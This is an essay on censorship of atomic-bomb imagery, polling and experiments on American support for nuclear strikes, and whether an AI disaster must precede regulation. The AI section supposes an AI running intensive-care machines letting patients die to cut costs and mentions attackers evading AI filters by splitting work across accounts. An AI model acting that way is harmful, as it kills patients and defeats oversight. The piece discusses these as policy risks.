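Mitchell calls the suppression of the films "airtight". Braw concluded that censorship kept the world from knowing "for several years" what nuclear weapons do to people. But she also found that the censorship in Japan was "lacking in almost all respects" when judged for efficiency and consistency. The Chugoku Shimbun's files and Shigesawa's archives have since strengthened the case that it was patchy.

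The authorities kept the films from nearly everyone until 1970. They kept most photographs of victims from most Japanese people until 1952, though a local paper managed to print three. They did much less to stop written accounts from reaching Americans, who could read Burchett's story in 1945 and Hersey's in 1946.

Officials certainly meant to keep the films from the public. According to a memorandum of January 1946, the occupation's information section feared the Japanese footage "might be inflammatory". Their reasons are less clear. McGovern told Mitchell that the authorities did not want people to see what the bomb had done to women and children while they were planning more tests, and that "we were sorry for our sins". He was there, but he said this more than 35 years later. The height of the explosions was a real military secret, which explains why officials classified the Japanese film.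 The colour reels contained no secrets, and McGovern's explanation for withholding them is the most convincing one available. Shigesawa adds that military leaders in 1945 wanted to correct the "popular misconception" that the bomb had made armies and navies obsolete, which gave them a motive for playing it down, but she has no document that connects this worry to the films.

### The argument from timing

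These are the dates on which pictures of victims became available, set against Boyer's three waves of American nuclear fear:

| Date | What appeared | American concern at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 September 1947 | Kikkawa's scars in *Life* | First wave, already fading |
| 29 September 1952 | Matsushige's photographs in *Life* | Between the first and second waves |
| 1959 | Japanese newsreel footage in *Hiroshima Mon Amour* | Second wave, when many worried about fallout |
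| 3 August 1970 | Barnouw's film on public television | Long lull |
| June 1982 | Colour footage in *Prophecy* | Third wave |

The first wave of protest came when Americans had seen almost nothing of the victims, while the protesters of the early 1980s could see them in magazines, books and documentaries. The pictures may have helped turn fear into protest, and protest might have come sooner if the government had released them. Braw was sympathetic to the Japanese historian Seiji Imahori, who thought that silencing the survivors had missed a chance to change the course of events.

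Most of the dates in the table don't fit that idea. *Life* published Matsushige's photographs in 1952, and no American movement followed. The wave later that decade had an obvious cause in fallout from nuclear tests. The 1970 broadcast attracted much attention, but the lull lasted another ten years. American television widely used the colour footage for the fiftieth anniversary in 1995, but Mitchell himself saw "no strong shift in American attitudes" to the use of the bomb.

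Even the 1982 march is weaker evidence of the pictures' influence than it looks. On 12 June that year, well over half a million people marched against nuclear weapons in New York. *Prophecy* was shown at the Japan Society there the same month, so very few of the marchers can have seen it. Iwakura's donors had paid for the footage by 1980 because they already opposed the bomb, so the colour film's release was more a result of the movement than a cause of it. Many of the marchers would probably have come without any pictures, because they were also worried about the arms build-up of Reagan's first term.

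The evidence that pictures influenced people is stronger for Japan. Hundreds of thousands of people bought the Asahi Graph issue in August 1952, less than two years before the Castle Bravo test and the mass petition that followed it. The photographs may have prepared people to react as they did, though the sick fishermen and the radioactive tuna would probably have alarmed them anyway.

No one can know what releasing the pictures earlier would have done. Wetherall doubts that even the most graphic film could have stopped the arms race in the late 1940s, with Stalin in power in Moscow and anti-communism rising in Washington. He is probably right about governments, but the pictures might still have affected the public.

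Mitchell's life is an example of the effect people hope for. He grew up afraid of nuclear war in the 1950s and 1960s but had never been to a protest. In June 1982 he went to see *Prophecy* and heard Sussan speak. By the end of the year he was editing Nuclear Times, the American movement's leading magazine, and he later spent a month in Hiroshima and Nagasaki, as he recalls in *New Film Explores U.S. Suppression of Key Footage from Hiroshima and Nagasaki* (2020). He had gone to the screening partly because he "always loved a good 'cover-up'", so the secrecy may have drawn him as much as the subject did.

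## Does knowing the victims' suffering turn people against the bomb?

Greg Mitchell changed the course of his career after he saw what the bomb had done to people. Researchers have studied how common that kind of reaction is, mostly among Americans. In one experiment, people who read about injured civilians became much less willing to approve of a nuclear strike. In another, more than half preferred a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 civilians to a ground war that would kill 20,000 American soldiers. Nobody seems to have combined the two by having people read about the civilians' injuries and then choose between the strike and the ground war, which is the choice Truman's defenders say he faced.

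### Two American stories

Henry Stimson, secretary of war when the bombs fell, set out what became the standard defence of the bombing in *Harper's* in February 1947. He wrote that an invasion of Japan might have caused more than a million American casualties, that a harmless demonstration might have failed, and that the bomb gave Japan's leaders the shock they needed to surrender. He accepted that it had killed more than 100,000 Japanese and called its use the "least abhorrent choice". Historians have since found much lower casualty estimates in the planning papers of June 1945, though some still defend his figure.

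In this story the bomb ended the war and saved lives, including Japanese lives. In the National WWII Museum's *Should Atomic Bombs Never Be Used as a Weapon?*, Truman reasons that millions on both sides would live because of it. Many veterans also testify that they believe the bomb saved their own lives. Paul Fussell, an infantry lieutenant wounded in France who expected to join the invasion of Japan, wrote in his 1981 essay "Thank God for the Atom Bomb" that he and his comrades cried with relief when they heard the news.

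The other story is about the people under the bomb. The United States deliberately killed tens of thousands of civilians, and no forecast of casualties from an invasion can excuse it. Admiral William Leahy, Truman's chief of staff, wrote in 1950 that his country had adopted an ethical standard "common to the barbarians of the Dark Ages". Some people who tell this story add that the killing was unnecessary. American Heritage's *Did We Really Need to Drop the Bomb?* (2026) argues that there were alternatives, and the philosopher Michael Walzer thinks the United States should have reconsidered its demand for unconditional surrender. In his view, Japan had to be defeated but, unlike Nazi Germany, did not have to be completely overthrown.

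Survivors' accounts support the second story but don't refute the first, because Stimson had already acknowledged the deaths. Someone who thinks the bomb prevented a larger slaughter can believe these accounts completely and still conclude that an invasion would have caused far more such suffering.

The two stories came into conflict at the Smithsonian's National Air and Space Museum in Washington. For the fiftieth anniversary in 1995, its curators planned to display part of the Enola Gay, the plane that bombed Hiroshima, with a history of the decision and objects from the two cities, including a schoolchild's lunch box with the food inside burned black. The Air Force Association and the American Legion objected that the drafts gave too much attention to Japanese victims and too little to Japanese aggression. In September 1994 the Senate called the script "revisionist and offensive". The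 curators rewrote it several times, but in January 1995, after a dispute over how many Americans an invasion would have killed, the Smithsonian cancelled the exhibition. The museum's director, Martin Harwit, resigned in May. Visitors that summer saw the plane with very little about the people it had bombed. Both sides seem to have assumed that the lunch box would make Americans think worse of the bombing, but the cancellation left that assumption untested.

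Critics in Asia object that a history that starts with the bombing and centres on Japanese victims can leave out the people Japan killed, though they do not deny the victims' suffering. In 1996 Japan proposed the ruined dome in Hiroshima for the World Heritage List. China replied that other Asian countries had suffered the greatest losses in the war, and warned that people who denied this might misuse the listing. Some Japanese agree with the critics. Sadako Kurihara, a poet who survived Hiroshima, wrote in the 1970s that people who hear its name answer with Pearl Harbor and the Nanjing massacre, and that Japan must clean its own hands before it can expect sympathy. The city's mayor apologised to the peoples of Asia and the Pacific in 1991, and three years later its museum added displays on Hiroshima's role as a military base. The bomb killed thousands of Koreans, but a Korean memorial stood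 outside the Peace Park until 1999.

### From 85 per cent to 35 per cent

Gallup found in August 1945 that 85 per cent of Americans approved of the bombings. According to Pew Research Center's *80 years later, Americans have mixed views* (2025), only 35 per cent now call them justified. The two figures are often compared, but the pollsters asked different questions in different ways.

| Survey | Question and method | Result |
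|---|---|---|
| Gallup, 1945 | Approve or not; face to face | 85% approved |
| Gallup, 1990 | Approve or not; by phone | 53% approved |
| Gallup, four surveys, 1991–2005 | Approve or not; by phone | 53–59% approved |
| Pew, 2015 | Justified or not; by phone | 56% justified, 34% not |
| Pew, 2025 | Justified, not justified or not sure; online or by phone | 35% justified, 31% not, a third not sure |

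Much of the drop since 2015 probably comes from the "not sure" option, which Pew had not offered before. Among people who gave an opinion, the share calling the bombings justified fell from 62 per cent in 2015 to 53 per cent in 2025, less than half the drop in the headline figures.

American approval of the bombings fell most at some point between 1945 and 1990. In those years Americans read Hersey and saw the photographs and films, but they also fought in Vietnam and came to regard Japan as an ally, so the victims' accounts cannot explain the whole fall. Approval then hardly changed for 15 years, even though American television showed the colour footage widely in 1995. Age may explain some of the more recent change. In 2025, 48 per cent of Americans over 65 called the bombings justified, compared with 27 per cent of those under 30.

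A November 1945 Roper poll for *Fortune* magazine offered more choices, and researchers have repeated it twice. *What do Americans really think about the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki?* (Sagan and Sinclair, 2024) reports the latest round, which had 2,000 respondents.

| What the United States should have done | 1945 | 2015 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used no atomic bombs | under 5% | 14.4% | 36.7% |
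| Demonstrated one on an unpopulated area first | about 14% | 31.6% | 20.9% |
| Dropped the two bombs, as it did | 53.5% | 28.5% | 19.4% |

In 1945 another 22.7 per cent wished the United States had quickly used many more bombs before Japan could surrender. By 2015 fewer than 3 per cent said so. This drop is the clearest sign in the polls that Americans have stopped hating the people of Hiroshima, but it does not show that survivors' accounts caused the change.

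### Would Americans do it again?

The polls are about a war that ended long ago, but *Atomic Aversion* (Press, Sagan and Valentino, 2013) tested attitudes to a future strike. Respondents read an invented news story about terrorists keeping stolen Russian nuclear weapons at a base in Syria. When nuclear and conventional strikes both had a 90 per cent chance of destroying the base, people preferred the conventional strike by about four to one. When the conventional strike's chance fell to 70 per cent, 51.4 per cent preferred the nuclear one, and at 45 per cent, 68.6 per cent did. Press said in Pacific Standard's *How We Learned to Set Aside Our Moral Qualms and Love* that "you barely have to put a finger on the scale".

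Each version went to only about 150 people, so the margin of error was around eight points either way. The 51.4 per cent may not reflect a true majority, but the rise from about 20 per cent to nearly 70 is far too large to be chance.

In another version, the nuclear strike was again twice as likely to work, but it would kill 25,000 Syrian civilians, against 100 for the conventional one. Only 39 per cent preferred it, about 30 points fewer than in the version with similar odds and no such gap in deaths. Press was surprised that the figure was so high, but the drop shows that a large number of foreign deaths put off many people who would otherwise have used the bomb. *Americans Don't Think That Using Nuclear Weapons Is a Taboo* (Washington Monthly, 2011) reports that most people who kept to conventional weapons worried about setting a dangerous precedent, while fewer gave a moral reason. Those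 answers are closer to Sagan's idea of a cautious tradition than to Tannenwald's idea of a taboo.

Sagan and Valentino (2017), in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, then recast Truman's choice as a modern war. In their scenario, Iran has attacked the United States and more than 10,000 American troops have died. The president can continue a ground invasion that will kill another 20,000, or bomb an Iranian city to end the war. In *Does the Noncombatant Immunity Norm Have Stopping Power?*, Sagan and Valentino report that 56 per cent of respondents preferred a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 civilians. In another group, 67 per cent preferred a conventional strike with the same death toll to the invasion. The 11-point difference is a rough measure of how much people minded the weapon itself.

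Support fell when the strike would kill two million people, but Sagan told Stanford News (2017) that 60 per cent would still have approved. He called this the study's "most shocking finding".

One group could also choose a peace deal that let Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, keep his spiritual role but not his political power. In that group, 41.1 per cent chose the deal and 40.3 per cent still preferred to bomb the city. Preble (2017), in *How Americans Feel About Going to (Nuclear) War*, interprets this result as a desire for vengeance, and some respondents did write that Iranians needed to "be taught a lesson". He also points out that Iran was the country Americans liked least and that it had struck first in the story, so respondents might answer differently about another enemy.

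Gelpi and Assaf (2020) object that such experiments use invented stories, without the political stakes of a real decision. This is a fair complaint, and the experiments could either overstate or understate support for a strike. A real president would hear from allies and generals who opposed a strike, but real dead soldiers would make people angrier than fictional ones do.

### When the story includes the injuries

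The Iran respondents knew how many civilians would die, but a bare number may not move people much, as Lewis Gannett complained in 1946. In 2018 two political scientists, Koch and Wells, tested whether a description of the harm would do more (*Do Americans Support Using Nuclear Weapons Because They Don't Understand the Consequences?*, 2019). They offered Americans a nuclear or a conventional strike on a country that was trying to build nuclear weapons. One group got no details about the aftermath, another read what each kind of weapon would do to buildings and the environment, and a third read what each would do to civilians.

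Without the details about the civilians, 22 per cent of people chose the nuclear strike, compared with 14 per cent of those who read them. Koch and Wells also asked whether people would approve if the president ordered a nuclear strike, regardless of their own choice. Approval was 67 per cent without the details and 35 per cent with them.

The second effect is much larger because many people who would not choose a nuclear strike themselves would go along with a president who did. The description of the injuries seems to have mainly affected these people. If survivors' accounts work the same way, they may matter less for converting people who want to use the bomb than for making everyone else less willing to accept its use.

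Some respondents were mistaken about what the bomb does. One chose the nuclear strike because "I would rather people not suffer", apparently believing that it killed everyone at once. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, had encouraged a similar idea in November 1945 when he told a Senate committee that radiation was a pleasant way to die. A single survivor's account can correct this belief.

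People who read about the civilians also felt more sympathy for them and were less inclined to blame them for what their government had done, according to Peace Science Digest's *Awareness of the Specific Harm Caused by Nuclear Weapons Reduces Americans' Support* (2022). Self-interest may explain some of the effect, since the descriptions also made people think about being bombed themselves. In a second experiment, Koch and Wells found that warning people about nuclear retaliation also reduced support.

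These respondents answered soon after reading and saw no counterarguments. In *Atomic Arguments and Counter-Arguments*, Sagan and Valentino (2025) tried to reproduce a public debate by giving people arguments for and against using the bomb. They reasoned that an argument against using it works best if it is new to people, concerns something they care about and holds up when they hear the reply. They tested messages about international law, military effectiveness and precedent, and most had only "modest and reversible effects". The warning that an American strike would encourage other countries to use nuclear weapons had the largest effect. *Ten Years of Collaboration and a New Approach to Nuclear Public Opinion*, an account by CISAC, Stanford's security studies centre, describes the effect of moral arguments as much smaller. Valentino said that the other messages were "largely washed out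 by counterarguments".

The 2025 experiment tested an argument that killing civilians is wrong, not an account of one civilian's death, so it doesn't show how testimony would affect people. A survivor's account probably passes the first two tests, since many Americans don't know about radiation sickness and most care about burned children. But Stimson's reply is obvious, and more than half of the people in the Iran experiment reached his conclusion unprompted.

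### How people can reject 1945 and accept another strike

Two surveys taken about a month apart in the summer of 2024 seem to contradict each other. In one, by the Human Security Lab at UMass Amherst, 83 per cent of Americans said it should never be legal to launch another nuclear strike on an area where civilians live. In the other, Sagan and Sinclair found that 41.3 per cent would ultimately have used a nuclear bomb on at least one Japanese city. People in the first survey judged a general rule, while those in the second chose what to do in a war where following that rule had a downside.

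Sagan and Sinclair first asked Roper's old question, then told the 36.7 per cent who wanted no atomic bombs at all that Japan had refused to surrender. Only 45.8 per cent of that group, about one in six of everyone surveyed, then said they would end the war at once and let Japan keep its government. Others switched to a demonstration strike or more conventional bombing. The researchers also told people who had originally chosen a demonstration that it had failed, and 82 per cent of them then accepted attacks on cities.

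These results show that much of the disapproval is soft, but the article describes follow-up questions only for people who had opposed bombing cities. No one reminded the bombing's supporters of the schoolchildren on Miyuki Bridge. Koch and Wells's results suggest that their support might have proved just as soft if someone had.

Some people also reject the 1945 bombings for reasons unrelated to the victims. Nearly 16 per cent said they wanted to stay out of other countries' affairs, and one wrote that Americans should "take care of poverty in their own home". Someone with this view might support a nuclear strike if a foreign country attacked the United States.

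A third explanation is that people's choice depends on what they compare the nuclear strike with. The psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues have used the Iran story in surveys since 2019. In *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026), they gave 2,957 participants versions of the story that varied how many American soldiers the ground war would kill. When the story mentioned no American deaths, 13.8 per cent preferred the nuclear strike that killed 100,000 Iranians. At 40,000 American deaths, 50 per cent did. With only 100 Americans at risk, more than 20 per cent chose a strike, and it made little difference whether it would kill 100,000 people or two million. The researchers attribute this partly to psychic numbing, in which people's feelings don't grow with the number of victims.

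The researchers then offered both strikes together. Among people who had first seen only the strike that would kill two million Iranians, overall support for using a nuclear weapon rose from 27.6 to 40 per cent once they could choose the smaller one. One person who switched called it "kind of like a bargain" and admitted to hating the thought. This respondent still cared about Iranians, but 100,000 deaths looked merciful beside two million. An official who wanted a president to approve a strike could get a similar effect by adding a worse option to the list.

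Women's answers also depended on the question. Pew found that 51 per cent of men but only 20 per cent of women said the 1945 bombings were justified. In the Iran surveys, women were more likely than men to choose a nuclear strike whenever the story gave the number of American soldiers who would otherwise die. When it gave no number, men were more likely to choose one. The researchers think women cared more than men about protecting the troops. If they are right, the same women could feel strongly for both the victims of a past war and their own country's soldiers in a future one.

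Many people did object on moral grounds. The two most common themes in the written explanations were that killing innocent people is wrong and that one nuclear attack would invite others. Each was the main theme for about 23 per cent of respondents, and well over 90 per cent of both groups chose the ground war. The 2013 finding that objectors mostly worry about precedent therefore does not hold everywhere. The target was a terrorist base in the story about Syria and a city in the story about Iran.

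Truman recoiled from the bomb and defended its use within a day or so. On 10 August 1945 he halted the atomic attacks in horror. The next day he wrote in a letter that "Nobody is more disturbed over the use of Atomic bombs than I am", but added that when one deals with a beast, one has to "treat him as a beast".

### What hearing a survivor does

Koch and Wells used written descriptions of what bombs do. There is much less research on the effect of hearing a survivor in person. In *How have A-bomb survivors' testimonies influenced American high school students?*, Takashi (2018) analysed answers from 1,014 students who had taken part in the Hibakusha Stories school visits. After the Korean survivor Lee Jong-gun spoke at Calhoun School in 2015, 13 of the 49 students who answered said their views about the bombs and survivors had changed significantly, and 16 said slightly. After Shigeko Sasamori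 spoke to 58 students there in 2014, nine said their views had changed a lot and 29 a bit.

About six in ten students reported some change, and most of them called it small. When asked what had changed, many said they had not known what the bomb really did. Most students also tended to regard the bombing as inhumane, but some may have thought so before the talk. The figures for the two talks come from only one private school and rely on asking students whether they had changed, and it is easy to say yes when a survivor has just visited.

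The students' answers are good evidence that a talk gives young people information and moves some of them. They are little evidence of whether it would change a listener's view of Stimson's argument, because Takashi did not ask the students to decide whether to bomb a city to save soldiers, as the Iran respondents had to.

Ohba (2014), in *Follow-up survey of understanding and conveying hibakusha testimony in English*, studied how American students who had heard survivors speak in Hiroshima described the talks to friends at home. The students had understood the accounts as a whole. What they passed on depended on their friends' interests and knowledge, and they dropped some details and expanded on others. So at least some of what survivors say outlasts the visit and reaches people who were not there, but Ohba did not study whether it changes opinions about the bomb.

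Brief written lessons may do very little. Faber (2026), in *Findings From An Educational Survey About Nuclear Disarmament*, randomly assigned 172 people to read historical and humanitarian information, to read about today's arsenals, or to read nothing. The three groups gave nearly the same answers about nuclear policy. Those who read the historical and humanitarian information thought abolition slightly more likely, but the difference was small enough to be chance. The participants, recruited through university mailing lists and near Harvard, already strongly supported a promise never to use nuclear weapons first, so their support could not rise much. With fewer than 60 people per group on average, she could have detected only a large effect.

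Rigorous studies are scarce in this field. Kause, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *People's Responses to Nuclear Weapons*, found 256 articles published between 1987 and January 2024, and 22 per cent of them used samples representative of the general population. Researchers had registered their plans in advance for only four studies. Most participants were American, so researchers know least about people in other nuclear-armed countries such as Russia and China.

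No one seems to have randomly assigned people to hear a survivor or an ordinary history lesson, given both groups the Iran choice, and asked them again a year later. That experiment would show whether sympathy for the victims of 1945 survives a story about American soldiers, and how long it lasts. It could also include a talk by a veteran like Fussell, since in a real crisis people would hear from both. Someone could do part of this work without a new talk by asking the students who heard Lee and Sasamori, now in their twenties or about thirty, what they think.

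## Must a disaster come before people act on AI?

Americans who read about injured civilians became less willing to approve a nuclear strike, so learning what a disaster did to its victims can change what people will accept. Those who worry about AI now disagree on the separate question of whether people need a disaster before they act at all. The scientists who built the atomic bomb disagreed on the same question in the summer of 1945, when they still had some chance of influencing whether it would be dropped on a city.

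### An island or a city

In June 1945, seven Manhattan Project scientists in Chicago, chaired by the physicist James Franck, already lived with the vision of a Pearl Harbor "repeated in thousandfold magnification" in every large American city. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) proposed that the United States first explode a bomb in a desert or on a barren island, in front of representatives of all the United Nations. Americans could then tell the world, "You see what weapon we had but did not use", and invite other countries to help control it. The committee feared that a surprise attack on Japan would horrify even friendly countries, and that nobody would then trust an American proposal to abolish the bomb. If Japan fought on after the demonstration, the United States could still bomb it, with the approval of the United Nations and the American public.

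The committee also saw a danger in showing the bomb to anyone. Unless governments agreed on controls, an arms race would begin "not later than the morning after our first demonstration". If agreement was hopeless, the committee preferred to show nothing for some years, so that other countries would join the race late and without knowing for certain that a bomb could work. A demonstration would frighten people, but it would also show them that the weapon was worth having.

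Edward Teller, who later led work on the hydrogen bomb, agreed that the world needed a warning but thought an attack might give a better one. On 2 July he wrote to Leo Szilard, a member of Franck's committee who was trying to rally scientists against an immediate attack on Japan. Teller saw no chance of outlawing any single weapon. He thought the only hope was to get rid of war, which required scientists to make the facts public so that people understood how deadly another war would be. "For this purpose actual combat-use might even be the best thing," he wrote in the letter, which Wellerstein (2012) quotes at length in *Martian perspectives*. He also told Szilard that he had worked on the bomb because the problems interested him, not simply out of duty.

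Teller changed his mind. In his memoirs, more than fifty years later, he wrote that the scientists should have worked out how to demonstrate the bomb over Tokyo and told Truman about it. Wellerstein points out that the Manhattan Project put no technical effort into any such plan.

James Conant, the president of Harvard, reasoned much as Teller did but had more influence because he sat on the committee that advised on the bomb's use. He recommended targeting a war plant closely surrounded by workers' houses. Jennet Conant writes in *From Triumph to Terror* that his main argument for using the bomb in war was that doing so would prove its "devastating strength" and show countries that armed conflict had become too destructive. Jewish Currents' *The Dilemma of the Atomic Bomb* adds that he thought people would not see how strict the controls had to be unless the bomb was used.

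Four physicists, Robert Oppenheimer, Arthur Compton, Enrico Fermi and Ernest Lawrence, advised the government against Franck's proposal. They concluded that no technical test would convince Japan to surrender, according to *The Manhattan Project*. Lawrence wrote that August that Oppenheimer had argued hardest that only destroying a city would be compelling. But their advice mainly concerned Japan's surrender, while Franck's committee had been asking what would persuade the rest of the world to control the bomb.

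Conant's biographer James Hershberg doubts that these men were entirely honest with themselves. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *James Hershberg's Interview* (2017), he leaves open whether they believed that only the most terrible use of the bomb would warn the world, or were rationalising something they knew would happen anyway.

### What the warning achieved

The bombing frightened Americans within hours, but it did not bring the controls Conant had hoped for. Within a couple of weeks of Hiroshima, Stalin told his advisers that "the equilibrium has been destroyed" and turned a low-key Soviet project into a crash programme. American and Soviet negotiators discussed control of the bomb at the United Nations in 1946 but failed to agree by the end of the year. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. Franck's committee had guessed that other countries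 would need three or four years to overcome the American lead.

Conant was not reassured either. That autumn he asked Harvard's librarian what it would take to microfilm the essential records of civilisation and bury copies in ten places. The librarian estimated 500,000 volumes and 2.5 billion pages, and advised against it, partly because the news would upset people. A year later Conant worried about Hersey's article and prompted Stimson to defend the bombing. He seems to have wanted people to fear another atomic bombing without feeling ashamed of Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

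No country has used the bomb in war in the eighty years since Hiroshima and Nagasaki, which is some evidence that Teller and Conant were right. But Tannenwald found no particular stigma attached to the bomb in 1945, and campaigners spent years creating one. A demonstration on an island would probably have alarmed Stalin just as much, since he was reacting to an American weapon that he did not have. It would have spared the people of both cities, but later campaigners would have had only a crater to show what the bomb could do.

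### The case for expecting a disaster first

*AI Hiroshima* applies this reasoning to AI, which has no example like the two destroyed cities. The most dangerous system might never provide one, because if it killed everyone, nobody would be left to learn from it. People could therefore feel more confident about AI than they ever did about the bomb as they enter the riskiest period, when the technology is new and they have not adapted to it.

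Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard textbook on AI, says the head of a leading AI company sees the industry as an arms race that only governments can stop. In *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (Whitworth, 2025), Russell said this person doubts governments will do so "unless there's a Chernobyl-scale disaster". Russell's examples of such a disaster include a small engineered pandemic and cyberattacks that bring down global communications, and he said any of them could kill thousands or millions of people. In NDTV's *"Chernobyl-Scale Disaster" Warning In AI Guru Stuart Russell's Note To World*, he recalled the executive calling such a disaster "the best case". Russell has not named the executive and nobody else has confirmed the conversation, but he told both reporters essentially the same story.

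The executive's reasoning applies even if company heads understand the danger. They may still carry on, because anyone who stops alone will, in Russell's words, "just get replaced". A disaster would change this by pushing governments to stop everyone at once. Russell thinks governments should act without waiting for one. In Fortune (2026), he calls it "a total dereliction of duty" for them to let private companies play Russian roulette with everyone on earth.

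American policy gives the executive some support. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order that set up a voluntary 30-day government review of the most capable AI models before their release. No disaster prompted the order, but Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that he kept the review voluntary for fear of slowing American companies in their race with China.

Hershberg's doubt about Conant applies to the executive too. Someone who believes only a catastrophe can bring regulation has an excuse to keep building and little reason to campaign for a law.

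Chernobyl may also be a less hopeful model than the executive supposes. Within five months of the explosion in April 1986, governments adopted treaties on reporting nuclear accidents and on helping one another after them. But most countries with nuclear power stations kept running them. After an AI disaster, governments might likewise demand prompt reports of accidents while companies went on building more powerful systems.

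### A danger to the leaders themselves

Some people as worried about AI as Russell think that Chernobyl and the attacks of 11 September 2001 are the wrong comparisons. They argue that politicians could wait for such disasters because they were unlikely to be among the dead, whereas a single failure of a very powerful AI could kill everybody. Leaders who understood this would treat the risk like the threat of war with a rival power. On this view, most people are inattentive or misinformed, and campaigners can correct that without anyone dying first.

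The history of the bomb supports part of this argument. Kuznick cites Truman's recollection that on his first full day as president, in April 1945, James Byrnes told him about an explosive "great enough to destroy the whole world". Twelve days later, Stimson warned him that "modern civilization might be completely destroyed" (Hiroshima Peace Media Center's *Hiroshima and the World* quotes the passage more fully). Nobody had yet tested a bomb, but leaders had understood from physicists' calculations that it would be a danger to them.

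American, British and Soviet leaders all came to see the atomic bomb as a mortal threat in other hands, and they responded by trying to build it. Einstein signed a letter to Roosevelt in 1939 warning that Germany might be working on such a weapon, but for two years the president's committee did almost nothing. The British, whom the Germans were bombing, took the idea more seriously. The American project then grew enormous out of fear of a German bomb, and it continued after its leaders learned in late 1944 that Germany didn't have one.

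The company heads in Russell's story are in a similar position, racing to build AI that they believe could kill everyone, including them. Unlike an executive, a government can impose rules on every company in its territory, but it needs an agreement to bind a rival government.

Some politicians have changed their minds without waiting for a disaster. In RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, a former British defence secretary who had long regarded nuclear war as "the most dangerous threat facing humanity" calls for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The writer was retiring from Parliament at the time, so this is evidence that a politician can come to believe in the danger, but not that one in office will act on it.

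### Disasters that people misread

People who want immediate limits on AI also argue that a disaster might not help. *Will there be warning shots?*, a page on the companion website to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that an AI capable of killing everyone would not make clumsy mistakes that gave people time to shut it down. Any disaster that people survived would therefore probably come from a much weaker system, and people could easily draw the wrong lesson from the disaster. For example, if a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, companies might say they had to hurry to build an AI that could defend against pandemics.

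The website offers COVID as a precedent. Before the pandemic, some biosecurity experts had warned about laboratory accidents and about gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous to study them. Scientists still dispute whether COVID escaped from a laboratory. Despite that possibility, the riskiest research was continuing with few restrictions in August 2025.

The same page also gives a counterexample. American officials who already wanted to overthrow Iraq's government used the attacks of September 2001 as an excuse, although Iraq was largely unconnected with the attacks. Politicians could use a minor AI disaster in the same way to ban superintelligence, even if a simple system caused it, but only if they already wanted the ban.

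Campaigners for a pause in AI development add that people might not recognise the disaster. If an AI in charge of intensive-care machines let several thousand patients die to reduce costs and suffering, one hospital might blame a power cut and another a faulty software update, while relatives suspected murder. By the time investigators found the cause, much of the public would have lost interest, and the next such case would seem less shocking. The campaigners also think it callous to hope for deaths. They believe a disaster changes the minds of people who already know what it would mean, so explaining the danger has to come first.

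This is convincing about harm that is scattered across many places and has several possible causes, but less so about a single event with an obvious culprit.

### An AI-aided pandemic

Advocates of an immediate halt to work on the most powerful systems have turned these objections into a checklist. They argue that an event will lead to effective limits on AI only if it meets several conditions. The table applies seven of them to a pandemic that someone starts with AI's help.

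| Condition | What it asks | An AI-aided pandemic |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | Could it plausibly happen? | Yes: AI already helps more people to work on dangerous pathogens |
| Timely | Would it leave time to act? | Doubtful: governments would be busy with the sick while AI companies carried on |
| Visceral | Would people feel it? | Yes |
| Sudden | Would it happen quickly, so that people didn't get used to it? | Yes |
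| Unexpected | Would it surprise people enough to change their minds? | Yes |
| Attributable | Would people see that AI had caused it? | Probably not |
| Backlash | Would people turn against AI development? | Probably not |

Attribution, the judgement that AI caused this particular harm, is the hardest condition to meet. Scientists have not settled where COVID came from, or even the influenza of 1918, and a virus designed with AI might look no different from a natural one. An AI company could search its records for the conversation that helped the attacker, but companies do not keep every conversation, and their filters might not have flagged this one to be saved. The attacker could also have spread the work over several accounts and models, or used a model on a private computer. A company that did find the conversation might prefer to hide it.

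Even if people blamed AI, they might want more of it. Doctors would probably be using AI to look for treatments, and governments would have good reason to spend money on vaccines, protective equipment and AI systems that screen orders for synthetic DNA.

The argument about attribution is too pessimistic in one respect. Police might catch the person responsible and find their whole conversation with an AI on a laptop, or a terrorist group might boast of having used AI. Public belief that AI was involved could also be enough to make people act, whether or not it was accurate, as the case of Iraq shows.

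Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, thinks a catastrophe like Chernobyl is only a matter of time, according to Landymore (2026) in *AI Godfather Says to Get Ready for a Chernobyl-Style "Blackout"*. He gave a similar warning in an interview with Kennedy (2026), *'Godfather' of artificial intelligence warns an AI 'Chernobyl' is coming*. Investigators could probably trace a cyberattack to AI more easily than a biological virus, sometimes because of how fast the attack was carried out. But when hackers cut off power to about 230,000 Ukrainians in 2015, it returned within hours, and few people outside the security profession remember the attack. After a worse one, many people would want AI to defend the grid.

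Hiroshima met most of these conditions. It was visceral, sudden and unexpected, and nobody doubted its cause. But it did not provoke a backlash where one mattered most, since Stalin reacted by ordering a bomb of his own.

Governments have passed important laws after events that met only some of the seven conditions, so the length of the list can make success look too unlikely. If each condition had a 70 per cent chance of being met, independently of the others, an event would meet all seven about 8 per cent of the time, but the conditions are not independent.

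### Laws made before and after a disaster

The history of drug regulation best supports the view that people act only after a disaster. In 1937 a liquid medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide killed more than 100 Americans, and the next year Congress required companies to show that new drugs were safe. In 1957 a West German company began selling thalidomide, a sedative that many women took for morning sickness. It injured about 10,000 babies, many of whom had shortened or missing limbs, before doctors identified the cause in late 1961.

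The United States had few thalidomide cases because Frances Kelsey of the Food and Drug Administration had used her powers under the 1938 law to keep the drug off the market. The Washington Post told her story in July 1962, and by October Congress had passed a stricter law. Its best-known rule, that companies must prove their drugs work, would not have stopped thalidomide, which was an effective sedative. Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating drug companies since 1959, largely because of their prices, and his bill was in trouble when the scandal broke. Congress then passed much of it, but not his patent measures. West Germany had far more victims and did not require full proof of effectiveness until 1976.

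Thalidomide scores poorly on the checklist because the injuries accumulated over four years and doctors took about that long to find the cause. But Senator Kefauver already had a drug bill. The checklist's proponents name an available policy as a further condition, though they leave it out when grading events because it does not depend on the kind of disaster. In 1962, having a policy available seems to have mattered more than suddenness or even the number of victims.

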